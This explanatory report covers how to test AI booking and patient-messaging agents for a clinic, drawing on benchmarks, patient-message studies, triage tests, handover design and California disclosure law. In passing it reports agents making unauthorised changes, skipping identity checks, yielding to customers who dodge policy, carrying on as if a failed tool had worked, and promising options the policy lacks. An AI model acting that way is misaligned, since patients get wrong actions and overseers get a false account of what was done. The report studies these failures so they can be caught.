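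An agent that usually fails can still score high on the study's measure of outcome consistency. The measure is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks, so a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On the accompanying leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32 percent accuracy scores 0.69 for outcome consistency and one with 79 percent accuracy scores 0.50. The weaker agent scores higher mainly because it fails so consistently. A clinic should accept consistency figures only alongside the success rate.

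The researchers looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Violations fell markedly in the newest models, and severe ones were rare. On the same leaderboard, the most reliable agent broke a rule about 2 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the worst. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all models, but a run-time check can block most of them.

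Another AI model judged whether each conversation contained a violation, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also tried only one agent design per benchmark. With only 26 airline tasks, even an agent that failed none of them could fail about 11 percent of new tasks of the same kind.

They advise requiring more reliability as people supervise less. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a receptionist who checks its work, but it shouldn't replace her.

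### What newer models score

The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study includes no models from Meta, xAI or Alibaba. Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, from those three companies, have since led one of τ-bench's successors.

Scores on these tests go out of date quickly. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail tasks was below 25 percent. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a late-2026 leaderboard by a company that routes requests to AI models, ranks GPT-5.1 first, at 80 percent, on the airline tasks in the test's second version. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the providers that host a model, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers. A clinic should therefore run its release test on the service it will use.

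A high score may also mean that the test has become too easy. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents harder tasks for the same airline, shop and phone company. The researchers used a program to generate 2,000 varied but plausible sequences of tool calls, picked a representative set and built a customer's story around each one. They then made the customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wanted. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82 and 94 percent on the original tasks and between 28 and 61 percent on the harder ones. Because the researchers made these tasks hard on purpose, the lower scores are no better than the original ones as estimates of everyday performance, but they show how much a result depends on who writes the test.

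The third version, τ³-bench, added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the right policy, and sometimes has to learn from the documents that a tool exists. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze her card, but the bank's rules and her recent transactions require it to cancel the card instead. Shi and colleagues reported a best result of 25.5 percent, by GPT-5.2, and no model scored above 13.4 percent on pass^4. When the researchers gave the agent the right documents at the start, the best score was still 39.7 percent, so most of the difficulty was in applying the rules.

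Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has doubled since the test appeared in early 2026, but these are average scores and don't show how often a model succeeds four times in a row. A bank that let the leading model handle such requests without human review would still see about half of them go wrong. Rescheduling a scan is far simpler, but a clinic whose booking rules are spread across dozens of overlapping documents may have a similar problem.

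Phone calls are harder still for agents. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind the series, tests voice agents with simulated callers who interrupt and who have accents, background noise and bad connections. Voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks, while text agents completed about 54 percent without extended reasoning and about 85 percent with it. Voice agents usually failed early, when they misheard one letter of a name or code and could not confirm the caller's identity. Victor Barres, one of the test's developers, wrote in May 2026 that within about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap to the weaker text agents, those without extended reasoning. A supplier's text results are therefore poor evidence of how well an agent will handle the clinic's phone calls.

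### Errors in the tests themselves

SABER found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. According to the Princeton leaderboard, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some tasks were ambiguous, and others asked for flights on dates that had already passed. In the worst errors, the answer key contradicted the policy, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

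The best accuracy on *τ-bench (airline, original)* is 58.8 percent across all 50 tasks, but 83.1 percent on the 26 sound ones. Anyone who took the first figure as a measure of the agents' ability would have blamed them for many mistakes in the answer key. Sierra has since corrected the tasks in τ³-bench, using audits by Amazon and others. A clinic that writes its own test should expect similar errors and have someone other than the author work through every task. Shi and colleagues had two independent reviewers do this for each banking task.

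Sound tasks can still leave most of the policy barely tested. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used AI judges to count how many of the airline's rules came up in at least three tasks where the customer's request conflicted with the rule. Even on the corrected τ³-bench tasks, one judge put the share at 31 percent and another at 46 percent. On either count, an agent could get a perfect score when more than half of the rules had come up in fewer than three such tasks.

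The gap between the two judges is a reason for caution. Koren and colleagues also had a person rate 50 tasks on three measures and compared her ranking with those of three AI judges. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judges of this quality can help find suspicious cases among thousands of transcripts, but they are a weak basis for claiming that violations occur in less than 1 percent of calls, because the judge's own errors may be more common than the violations. The clinic can check a judge as it would check a human reviewer, by mixing in transcripts with known errors.

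#### Simulated customers

Simulated customers have faults too. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that theirs sometimes invented details that weren't in their instructions or ended the conversation before the task was complete, either of which can make a good agent fail. Faults that make the task easier than a real call are harder to spot. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulated users unintentionally give away what should happen later in the conversation.

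Balaji and colleagues tried to show that their simulated conversations were realistic by having an AI judge grade them with the form their company uses for real calls. The conversations scored 84 percent overall, which they describe as comparable to real ones. But the form covers qualities such as empathy, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request, so real and simulated calls can get the same grade even if only the real callers mumble, change their minds and mention chest pain as an afterthought. A clinic would learn more by building test calls from its own recordings, with patients' details removed, and checking whether the agent fails as often on them as on invented ones.

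#### The right result by the wrong route

The final database can be correct even if the agent skipped a required step. Suppose the agent moves the right patient's scan without asking for her date of birth. The agent passes because the calendar is correct, but it would also have moved the scan if her ex-husband had asked. The calendar also doesn't show whether the agent told her the right time. Keren and colleagues note that τ-bench can check individual actions and what the agent tells the customer, but most tasks leave these checks out of the main score.

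Balaji and colleagues built JourneyBench to catch agents that skip steps, such as a loan agent that approves an application without the required risk assessment. The test compares the agent's sequence of tool calls with the prescribed one, and a conversation with any missing, extra or misplaced call scores zero. If the sequence is right, the score is the share of details, such as account numbers and amounts, that the agent entered correctly.

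Researchers tested two kinds of agent in 703 simulated conversations. The first had the entire procedure in its instructions. In the second, ordinary software showed the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. GPT-4o scored 0.56 with the first design and 0.72 with the second. When a tool failed during the call, the gap was much wider (0.51 and 0.86) because the first agent often continued as if the tool had worked. When the caller left out required information, even the second design scored only 0.53.

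GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores matter little now. The comparison between the two designs is more likely to hold because both used the same model, though a newer model might gain less from the extra software. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the second design in its own call-centre products, so an independent replication would be welcome.

Scoring the whole sequence is too strict for some purposes. An agent that looks up the calendar twice before making the right booking does no harm but scores zero. A clinic could instead list the few steps that must come before each write action, such as the identity check before any change and the patient's agreement before any charge. It would then fail an agent that skips a required step and ignore harmless extra steps.

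### Where the pass mark comes from

Any pass mark is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. Utah's prescription pilots, for example, use fixed pass marks. Since nothing changes abruptly at 98 or 99 percent, it's fair to ask why a system just above the line should be acceptable and one just below it dangerous.

The clinic can better justify its limit on the failure rate if it bases the limit on harm and volume. It decides how many errors of a given kind it could tolerate in a year, then divides by the number of times the agent will do the task that year. If the clinic reschedules 10,000 visits a year and can tolerate 50 mistakes, the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.5 percent. By the 3/n rule, 600 test calls without a mistake would support the claim that the agent meets that limit. If the clinic could tolerate only one mistake a year, it would need 30,000 such calls, as many as the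 agent would handle in three years.

Refills are harder to test. Suppose the agent would handle 3,000 a year and the clinic could accept one seriously harmful error in ten years. That is a rate of 1 in 30,000, and showing that the agent meets it would take 90,000 test cases without such an error. Few clinics could write that many realistic cases, so a test of the agent alone won't justify removing prior review.

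A run-time check can reduce the number of test cases needed. For example, a program could compare each refill with the existing prescription and block any mismatch in drug or dose. If the agent makes such errors at most once in 1,000 refills, and the program misses at most one error in 30, harmful refills of this kind get through at most once in 30,000. The clinic could support the first figure with 3,000 test refills without such an error and the second with 90 planted errors that the program catches every time, for a total of 3,090 cases instead of 90,000. This works only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. Each bound also has a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so the combined risk could be as high as 10 percent. The program would not catch a refill that matches the prescription but should have waited for a blood test.

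An agent can reach almost any pass mark by handing every difficult call to staff, so the clinic has to report how many calls the agent handed over alongside its success rate on the rest.

Someone still has to choose the tolerable number of errors, which is a value judgement. Patients, doctors and regulators can debate a limit of "one harmful refill in ten years" much more easily than a success rate of "98 percent". They can also compare it with the number of errors staff make now. If receptionists book the wrong slot 200 times a year, requiring the agent to make no more than 50 such errors may keep a safer system out of use.

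The required success rate also depends on whether we count one clinic's requests or those of every clinic using the agent. One clinic may reasonably accept a serious refill error every ten years. If 200 clinics of the same size accept that rate from the same agent, there will be about 20 such errors a year, and a single faulty update could cause many at once. The supplier sees the total and can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, so it should meet a stricter standard than any one clinic would set.

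## Answers sent to patients unreviewed

A program can check whether a booking ended in the correct state, but a person has to judge whether an answer to a patient is true, whether it suits that patient, and what the patient is likely to do after hearing it. This makes answers slower and more expensive to test, and most studies have covered only part of that judgment.

### How an answer becomes medical advice

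An administrative answer concerns the clinic's arrangements, such as where to park. General health information, such as what a blood thinner does, applies to people in general. Patient-specific advice tells one patient what to do, given her illnesses and medicines.

The same sentence can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the patient asked. Suppose the agent says, "You don't need to do anything to prepare for this scan." This is administrative if the caller asked whether she has forms to fill in, and general health information if she only wanted to know what the scan involves. But the patient who rang on Monday evening had just asked whether to stop her blood thinner. To her, the sentence means she should keep taking it, so it is advice about her, even if the agent inferred it from an empty "preparation" field in the booking system.

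The clinic should therefore classify an answer by what the patient has said and what she will probably do next, since the topic and source document are poor guides. Even "carry on as normal until a nurse rings you" is advice, though a clinician could approve it in advance for callers whose scan is more than a week away.

### Five errors to test for

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The answer contains something untrue | The agent says the scan never involves a needle, but some patients need an injection of dye |
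| Omission | The answer leaves out something the patient needs to act safely | It tells her when to stop the tablets but not when to restart them |
| Ignoring the record | The answer suits most patients but not one with her history | It says to stop two days before, but her kidney disease keeps the drug in her body longer |
| False reassurance | The answer leaves her less worried than the facts justify | It blames her chest pain on the boxes she carried |
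| Misread wording | The answer is correct, but she takes it to mean something else | "Hold your tablet that morning" means "don't take it" to a nurse and perhaps "keep it" to her |

A grader can spot many false statements from the answer alone. She needs the patient's record to see that the agent ignored it, and she can find wording that patients misread only by asking them what they understood.

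*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a much more detailed list of errors, compiled at Stanford, where a language model drafts replies to patients' portal messages and clinicians edit them. The list began with errors that physicians and researchers knew of. The team then had a model apply it to 1,000 messages and propose new entries for errors it didn't cover. After a physician reorganised the result, the list had 59 error codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication, privacy, bias and accessibility.

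The team also built an automated checker, a language model that reads each message and draft and looks for these errors. One version also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. For comparison, a physician labelled 100 drafts and found at least one error in 57, nearly always in clinical reasoning. The researchers deliberately included many drafts that the checker had flagged, so this isn't the error rate for all drafts.

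When given past replies, the checker found 58 percent of the errors the physician had labelled, up from 29 percent without them, and 44 percent of its own labels were right, up from 23 percent. But a clinic that used it as a run-time check would still miss about two errors in five. Even when the researchers required only the right domain instead of the exact code, the checker found only 64 percent. It was particularly poor at detecting when a draft broke the clinic's own working rules, some of which were unwritten.

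### Why a good average can hide severe harm

Many studies ask clinicians to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and report the average. If a share x of the answers scores 1 and the rest score 5, the average is 5 − 4x, so with an average of 4.39, as many as 15 percent of answers could have the lowest score. Real ratings are rarely so extreme, but the average alone can't rule this out. A clinic might reasonably prefer an agent whose answers all score 4 to one that averages 4.4 but occasionally tells a patient to stop the wrong drug.

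*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems' replies to 51 real messages from cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. One system was the drafting tool built into Epic, the clinic's record software. The other two were the clinic's own systems, which retrieve relevant parts of the patient's record and then have GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reply. Six clinicians rated the replies without knowing which system had written them. For overall quality, Epic's tool averaged 2.95, the GPT-4.1 system 4.27 and the Gemini system 4.39. The clinicians thought that about 70 percent of the replies from the clinic's own systems needed no editing, compared with 28 percent of Epic's.

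Yet their comments describe errors that a patient might have acted on. All three systems told a man with prostate cancer to repeat his PSA blood test every six months, which was wrong in his situation. One Gemini reply included information about a medicine that wasn't in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, which is unnecessary. An average quality score doesn't distinguish needless fasting, a minor inconvenience, from a wrong follow-up schedule, which could delay treatment if the cancer returns.

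Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, and they state that the study does not establish clinical safety. Even if they had checked all 51 replies from one system and found no dangerous error, they could only have concluded from the 3/n rule that the rate of such errors was below about 6 percent. The clinicians also agreed less about whether a reply was correct than about whether it was empathetic. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy. A high overall rating may partly reflect a kind tone, since *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that AI drafts are praised most consistently for empathy.

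In 2023, for a paper that *The Lancet Digital Health* published the next year (*Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists in Boston then judged what might happen if a patient received the draft unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and a risk of death in one. The paper also calls the drafts generally acceptable, which is compatible with these ratings. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgently the patient needed care, which is a failure of escalation more than of medical knowledge.

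GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform. The method is still useful, because a clinic that wants to send answers without reviewing them first needs to know how bad the worst answers are and how often they occur.

### What patients do with an answer

A correct answer can still fail to help a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

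Given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. People using a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, about the same as the control group. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3 percent of cases, so they were much better at naming a condition than at judging how quickly somebody needed help.

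In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble picking the right condition from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 per conversation and of which only about a third were correct. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

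Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than people had, and they named the right condition in different scenarios. A clinic can therefore use simulated callers to test whether an agent books the right slot, but not to test whether patients understand its advice.

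The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in 2024, and its participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and a frightened patient may read more carefully or less carefully than the participants did. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will do better with real users.

Patients' satisfaction cannot replace a test of understanding. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged 16 of 100 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated these answers just as useful and empathetic as the others. A clinic will probably miss its agent's bad answers if it relies on a thumbs-up button to find them.

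### Trials in which nobody reviewed the answers first

Few trials have sent AI answers to real patients before a clinician saw them. Two from 2026 did, but in both the patients were due to see a doctor, who could correct a mistake.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in Google's health app with 802 American adults preparing for an appointment. The control group used a version with minimal instructions. The others used an agent that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8 percent of the agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of the control group.

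Three clinicians graded a sample of 272 completed conversations afterwards. They rated every step as safe in 93.7 percent of conversations with the structured agent and 96.4 percent of those with the simpler chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the remaining conversations, about 15 in total, at least one step scored 3 or less out of 5 for safety. A score of 3 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was in danger, and the published figures don't show how severe the worst case was.

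The grading was also incomplete. The clinicians saw only the conversation and its summary, so they could not notice advice that conflicted with an illness the patient hadn't mentioned. They graded only conversations that covered everything the patient had wanted to discuss, which excluded the 42 percent that ended earlier. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the patients' ratings and the clinicians', so patients' opinions were a poor guide to quality, as in the ChatGPT study. The researchers work for Google, which funded the study.

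The other trial tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment, suggests up to three diagnoses and proposes tests. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) reviews the trial. The investigators randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or have usual care. Consultations fell from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone. The results were about the same with and without staff help, and the investigators concluded that PreA can work autonomously.

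Basu objects that the trial had no planned measure of safety, such as how often PreA left out an important finding or made an unsupported claim. The objection seems right, because two groups can have equally short consultations and be equally satisfied while receiving the same dangerous answers. Basu recommends using such tools under clinicians' supervision for now.

Researchers can design trials of medical AI to measure harm to patients directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya in which experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days of a visit. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0 percent of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. The patients were treated by clinicians and didn't get answers directly from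 the model, so the result doesn't support sending answers unreviewed.

### What a release test for answers should contain

As with test calls, a clinic should start with real messages from its own patients. Cao and colleagues left out messages with attached images, conversations of several turns and questions that depended on earlier correspondence the researchers didn't have. Those exclusions suit a comparison of systems, but an unreviewed agent will receive all three kinds of message, so a release test should include them. The clinic also has to reconstruct each patient's record as it stood when the message arrived. At the Mayo Clinic, one AI reply drew on information that staff had entered after the patient wrote.

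At least two clinicians should then grade each answer by the worst thing that could plausibly happen if the patient acted on it. The grades might run from no effect through inconvenience and temporary harm to permanent harm or death. The clinic should report the number of answers at each grade and set a separate limit for each, rather than average the grades. It should also look closely at answers that only one grader considers dangerous. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, 15 of the 16 flagged answers were flagged by only one of the three physicians who read them, so a majority vote would have passed all 15.

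Graders should judge whether an answer is harmful, not whether they would have written it. In the Boston experiment, physicians replying unaided agreed on content at a rate close to chance (kappa 0.10). The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of error, although *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that studies commonly use it. Including unlabelled staff replies among the answers being graded would give the clinic a baseline for the agent.

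Testers should have the agent answer each message twice, once with the patient's record and once without it. If the record shows kidney disease that should change the advice and the agent gives the same advice both times, it has ignored the record. Without the record, a good agent would ask about the missing facts or say that it can't advise. Models may do this poorly. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and found the models particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Whenever a missing fact could change the advice, testers should count a fluent general answer in place of a question as an error.

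Finally, people like the clinic's patients should read or hear the answers and say what they would do next. The clinic should ask them questions that have a right answer, such as "Will you take your tablet on Wednesday evening?", because someone who has misunderstood will often say yes to "Was that clear?" It should include older patients and those who speak other languages, and use phone calls if the agent will work by phone.

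Clinicians' time limits how much such a test can prove. If two clinicians each review the same 3,000 answers at three minutes per answer, they need 300 hours in total. If they find no seriously harmful answer, the clinic can claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are seriously harmful. This may be more than enough for directions and approved general information, where serious harm is unlikely. But an agent that advises 5,000 patients a year about their medicines could still seriously harm up to five a year, so a test of this size would not justify sending such advice unreviewed.

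### The case for answering sooner

Waiting for a reviewed answer can also harm patients. Chen and colleagues at Stanford report that staffing has not kept up with the volume of portal messages, and that delayed replies and safety risks are rising. For example, a patient who asks on Friday whether to stop her blood thinner and gets no reply until Tuesday has to decide for herself in the meantime.

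A patient who has to wait for a clinic's answer may well ask a general chatbot instead. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, named the misuse of AI chatbots as the biggest health technology hazard of 2026. ECRI warns that these tools can give false or biased answers in an expert-sounding voice, and that their general versions have not been validated for healthcare. The article links their popularity to poor access to care, citing a survey in which 38 percent of respondents faced long waits for appointments. ECRI's warning is a reason to distrust unreviewed answers, but it can also support the case for a clinic to offer something better than the chatbots its patients already use after hours.

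Suppose that among 10,000 messages a year, delays seriously harm eight patients and staff errors harm four. An agent that answers at once and harms ten would be an improvement on that total of twelve, even though it makes more than twice as many harmful errors as the staff. These numbers are invented, and clinics probably don't know their own. The Oxford study also complicates the argument, because people who searched the web or relied on what they knew did at least as well as those who used a language model.

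A clinic can get much of the speed of unreviewed answers without most of the risk by having the agent send approved general information at once, tell the patient when a nurse will reply, and pass the personal question to the nurse. Anyone proposing fully unreviewed advice should show that it works better than this arrangement, not just better than the current backlog.

A randomised trial could compare the agent's unreviewed answers with nurses' replies. For one type of question, such as how to prepare for a scan, some patients would get an immediate answer from the agent, and others would get the approved information followed by a nurse's reply. Two weeks later, assessors who didn't know each patient's group would look for wrong doses, cancelled procedures and emergency visits. The trial would have to be large. Even with 9,691 patients, the Kenyan researchers could not rule out either a 45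 percent reduction or an 8 percent increase in the odds of treatment failure with the AI. A supplier with many clinics could run such a trial much more easily than a single practice.

### California's disclosure rule

California law does not forbid unreviewed answers, but it treats them differently from reviewed ones. Under Assembly Bill 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to send patients unreviewed clinical information must tell them that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. A letter or email needs the notice at the beginning, an online chat must display it throughout, and a phone agent must give it at the start and end of the call.

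The bill does not require the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. A receptionist's approval would not count, and presumably neither would a nurse's check the next morning, because the notice has to be in the message when the patient receives it. The bill sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read, so even a cursory review removes the requirement.

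The rule does not cover administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. In the Monday evening call, the patient rings to move a scan, so the agent does not have to give the notice at first. When she asks about her blood thinner, the notice becomes necessary, but the start of the call, when it was due, has passed. The simplest solution is to give the notice on every call. A facility or clinic that breaks the rule can face action against its licence, and a doctor can be brought before the state medical board. The law sets no standard of accuracy, so an agent can comply with it and still give dangerous advice.

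Another California law, AB 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars AI systems from using titles, letters after a name or phrases that imply a clinical licence, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. For example, a clinic's agent may not call itself "Nurse Amy". On September 30, 2026, California also enacted AB 1979, on health care services. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) lists a new chapter in the state's business code and amendments to two sections of the Civil Code that are part of the state's medical privacy law. It does not list any change to the section that contains AB 3030's disclosure duty. AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the act sets another date.

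## When the agent must hand over to a person

When the Monday evening caller asks whether to stop her blood thinner, the agent can escalate by connecting her to a nurse, or by putting her question in the nurse's queue and telling her when to expect a reply. It could instead refuse to advise on medicines, answer but say that it isn't certain, or give her the number of the nurse line. These three responses aren't escalation, because nobody at the clinic learns that she has a question and she has to take the next step herself.

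*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that check agents' behaviour, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the user to a person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells the user that a person will be in touch, or links directly to a live chat with a person. A phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count. The program then compares the result with a separate judgment of whether the conversation needed a person, so an agent can fail by missing a handover or by making an unnecessary one.

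A clinic would have to tighten this definition. It covers only the wording of the reply, so "a nurse will ring you" passes even if the agent never entered the request. A ticket also passes however long it waits, which is unsafe for a patient with chest pain. In an emergency the definition is also too strict, because it fails a reply that gives only a phone number. If the caller may be having a heart attack, the agent should tell her to ring 911 at once, because the clinic can't send an ambulance, and should also alert the nurse on call.

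### Who should decide on a handover

A fixed rule can trigger a handover only on something software can read exactly, such as an error code or a count. A classifier, a separate model that sorts messages into urgent and not urgent, can handle loose wording but makes mistakes. The agent can use the whole conversation, but it also has instructions to complete bookings.

| Trigger | Example | What should decide | Why |
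|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | "It's a bit tight across here" | A classifier or a keyword list detects it, and a fixed rule hands over | The agent may explain the symptom away |
| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | A fixed rule | The caller has already decided |
| Low confidence | Two patients have the same name and similar birth dates | A fixed limit on the estimated chance of error | The clinic should choose how much risk to accept |
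| No applicable rule | A caller wants to pay the deposit in three instalments | The agent, with a handover as the default | Noticing a gap means comparing the request with the whole policy |
| Repeated misunderstanding | The agent asks for the surname a third time | A fixed limit on attempts | Each further attempt looks reasonable on its own |
| Tool failure | The booking system returns an error | A fixed rule | Software receives the error directly |

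The clinic should run the keyword list and the classifier side by side to look for danger signs, and hand over to a person if either finds one. The list will always catch "chest pain" but will miss "tight across here". The classifier may catch both phrases but isn't guaranteed to catch either. The agent should not be able to overrule the list or the classifier when one of them finds a danger sign.

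Gaps in the policy are the hardest handover trigger to enforce without relying on the agent's judgment. For example, the payment program can refuse instalments, but the agent may still promise them. Testers should therefore include requests that the policy doesn't mention and count any improvised answer as a failure. Tool failures are much easier for software to handle, and leaving them to the agent is risky because agents in tests by Balaji and colleagues often continued as if a broken tool had worked.

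### When doubt justifies a handover

Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, E the cost of an error and H the cost of a handover. Acting costs pE on average and handing over costs H, so the agent should hand over when pE is greater than H, or p is greater than H/E. If a handover costs $6 in receptionist time and an error costs $600 to put right, the threshold for p is 1 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake. If an error costs $60, the agent can act with up to a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If missing a heart attack is counted as a $600,000 loss, the highest acceptable chance is 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, the clinic would need about 300,000 cases without an error to show that the agent's confidence can be trusted at that level. This is a strong reason to have a rule that sends every case with danger signs to a person, however confident the agent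 is.

The formula holds only if the person who takes over never makes a mistake. If staff get a share q of these cases wrong, the clinic should hand over when p − q is greater than H/E. If the agent is wrong 2.5 percent of the time and staff 2 percent, a $6 handover isn't worth it. H also has to include the patient's wait, which may be two minutes at noon and twelve hours at night.

The handover rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 calls with an estimated 1 percent chance of error go wrong. If the agent estimates 0.5 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, it keeps the call, which saves the clinic $6 but loses it $30 on average through errors.

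An agent's error estimates must be calibrated and must also separate the calls it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose an agent gets 3 percent of 10,000 calls wrong and gives every call a 3 percent chance of error. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 1 percent it hands over all 10,000 calls, at a cost of $60,000. Another agent with the same error rate gives 9,000 calls a 0.1 percent chance of error and the other 1,000 a 29 percent chance, both accurate. It hands over 1,000 calls for $6,000 and makes about nine errors on the rest, which cost $5,400. With no handovers, either agent would make about 300 errors, at a cost of $180,000.

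Asking a language model how sure it is may not produce a usable estimate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that stated confidence depends on how the prompt is worded. The clinic could instead run the same request several times, without carrying out any actions, and hand over to a person when the results differ. This would catch the unstable errors that Rabanser and colleagues found, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

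### Finding 50 urgent messages among 10,000

Suppose 50 of a clinic's next 10,000 messages are urgent, and its classifier detects 95 percent of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will catch 47 or 48 urgent messages and miss two or three. It will also flag about 500 of the 9,950 messages that aren't urgent. The nurse will get roughly 545 alerts, and about one in 11 will be for an urgent message.

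A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary messages and detects 80 percent of urgent ones, the clinic has about 400 fewer needless handovers but misses seven or eight more urgent messages. At $6 a handover, the clinic saves about $320 for each additional urgent message missed, which is too little to justify missing one about chest pain.

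Besides costing money, 500 needless handovers sit in the same queue as the real emergencies, and a nurse who has just read ten harmless alerts may read the eleventh less carefully. For some alerts, a clinic could have the agent first ask the patient a short question, such as whether the pain is there now, as long as the agent also hands over when the patient doesn't reply or the reply is unclear.

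Overall accuracy is useless for judging such a classifier, because one that never flagged anything would be right 99.5 percent of the time. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 5 percent of urgent messages, the clinic needs to test it on about 60 urgent messages and find no misses. A random sample would need about 12,000 messages to include that many, so the clinic should write urgent test cases, many of which should mention the danger sign in passing.

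### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how urgently to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The variations changed the patient's race or sex, added an obstacle such as lack of insurance, or had friends or family play down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

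In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), the tool wrongly told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool recognised the emergency in all 128 responses.

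The tool's explanations are more useful to a clinic than the percentage. In the asthma case, it identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A fixed rule triggered as soon as the tool named that sign would have sent the patient to a person.

In borderline cases, the recommendation also shifted in 13.3 percent of responses when friends or family had offered reassurance, compared with 3.3 percent when they had not. Nearly all of the shifted answers were still clinically acceptable, so this is weak evidence of harm. But tests should include reassuring remarks because callers often supply their own, as the Monday caller does when she blames her chest pain on carrying boxes.

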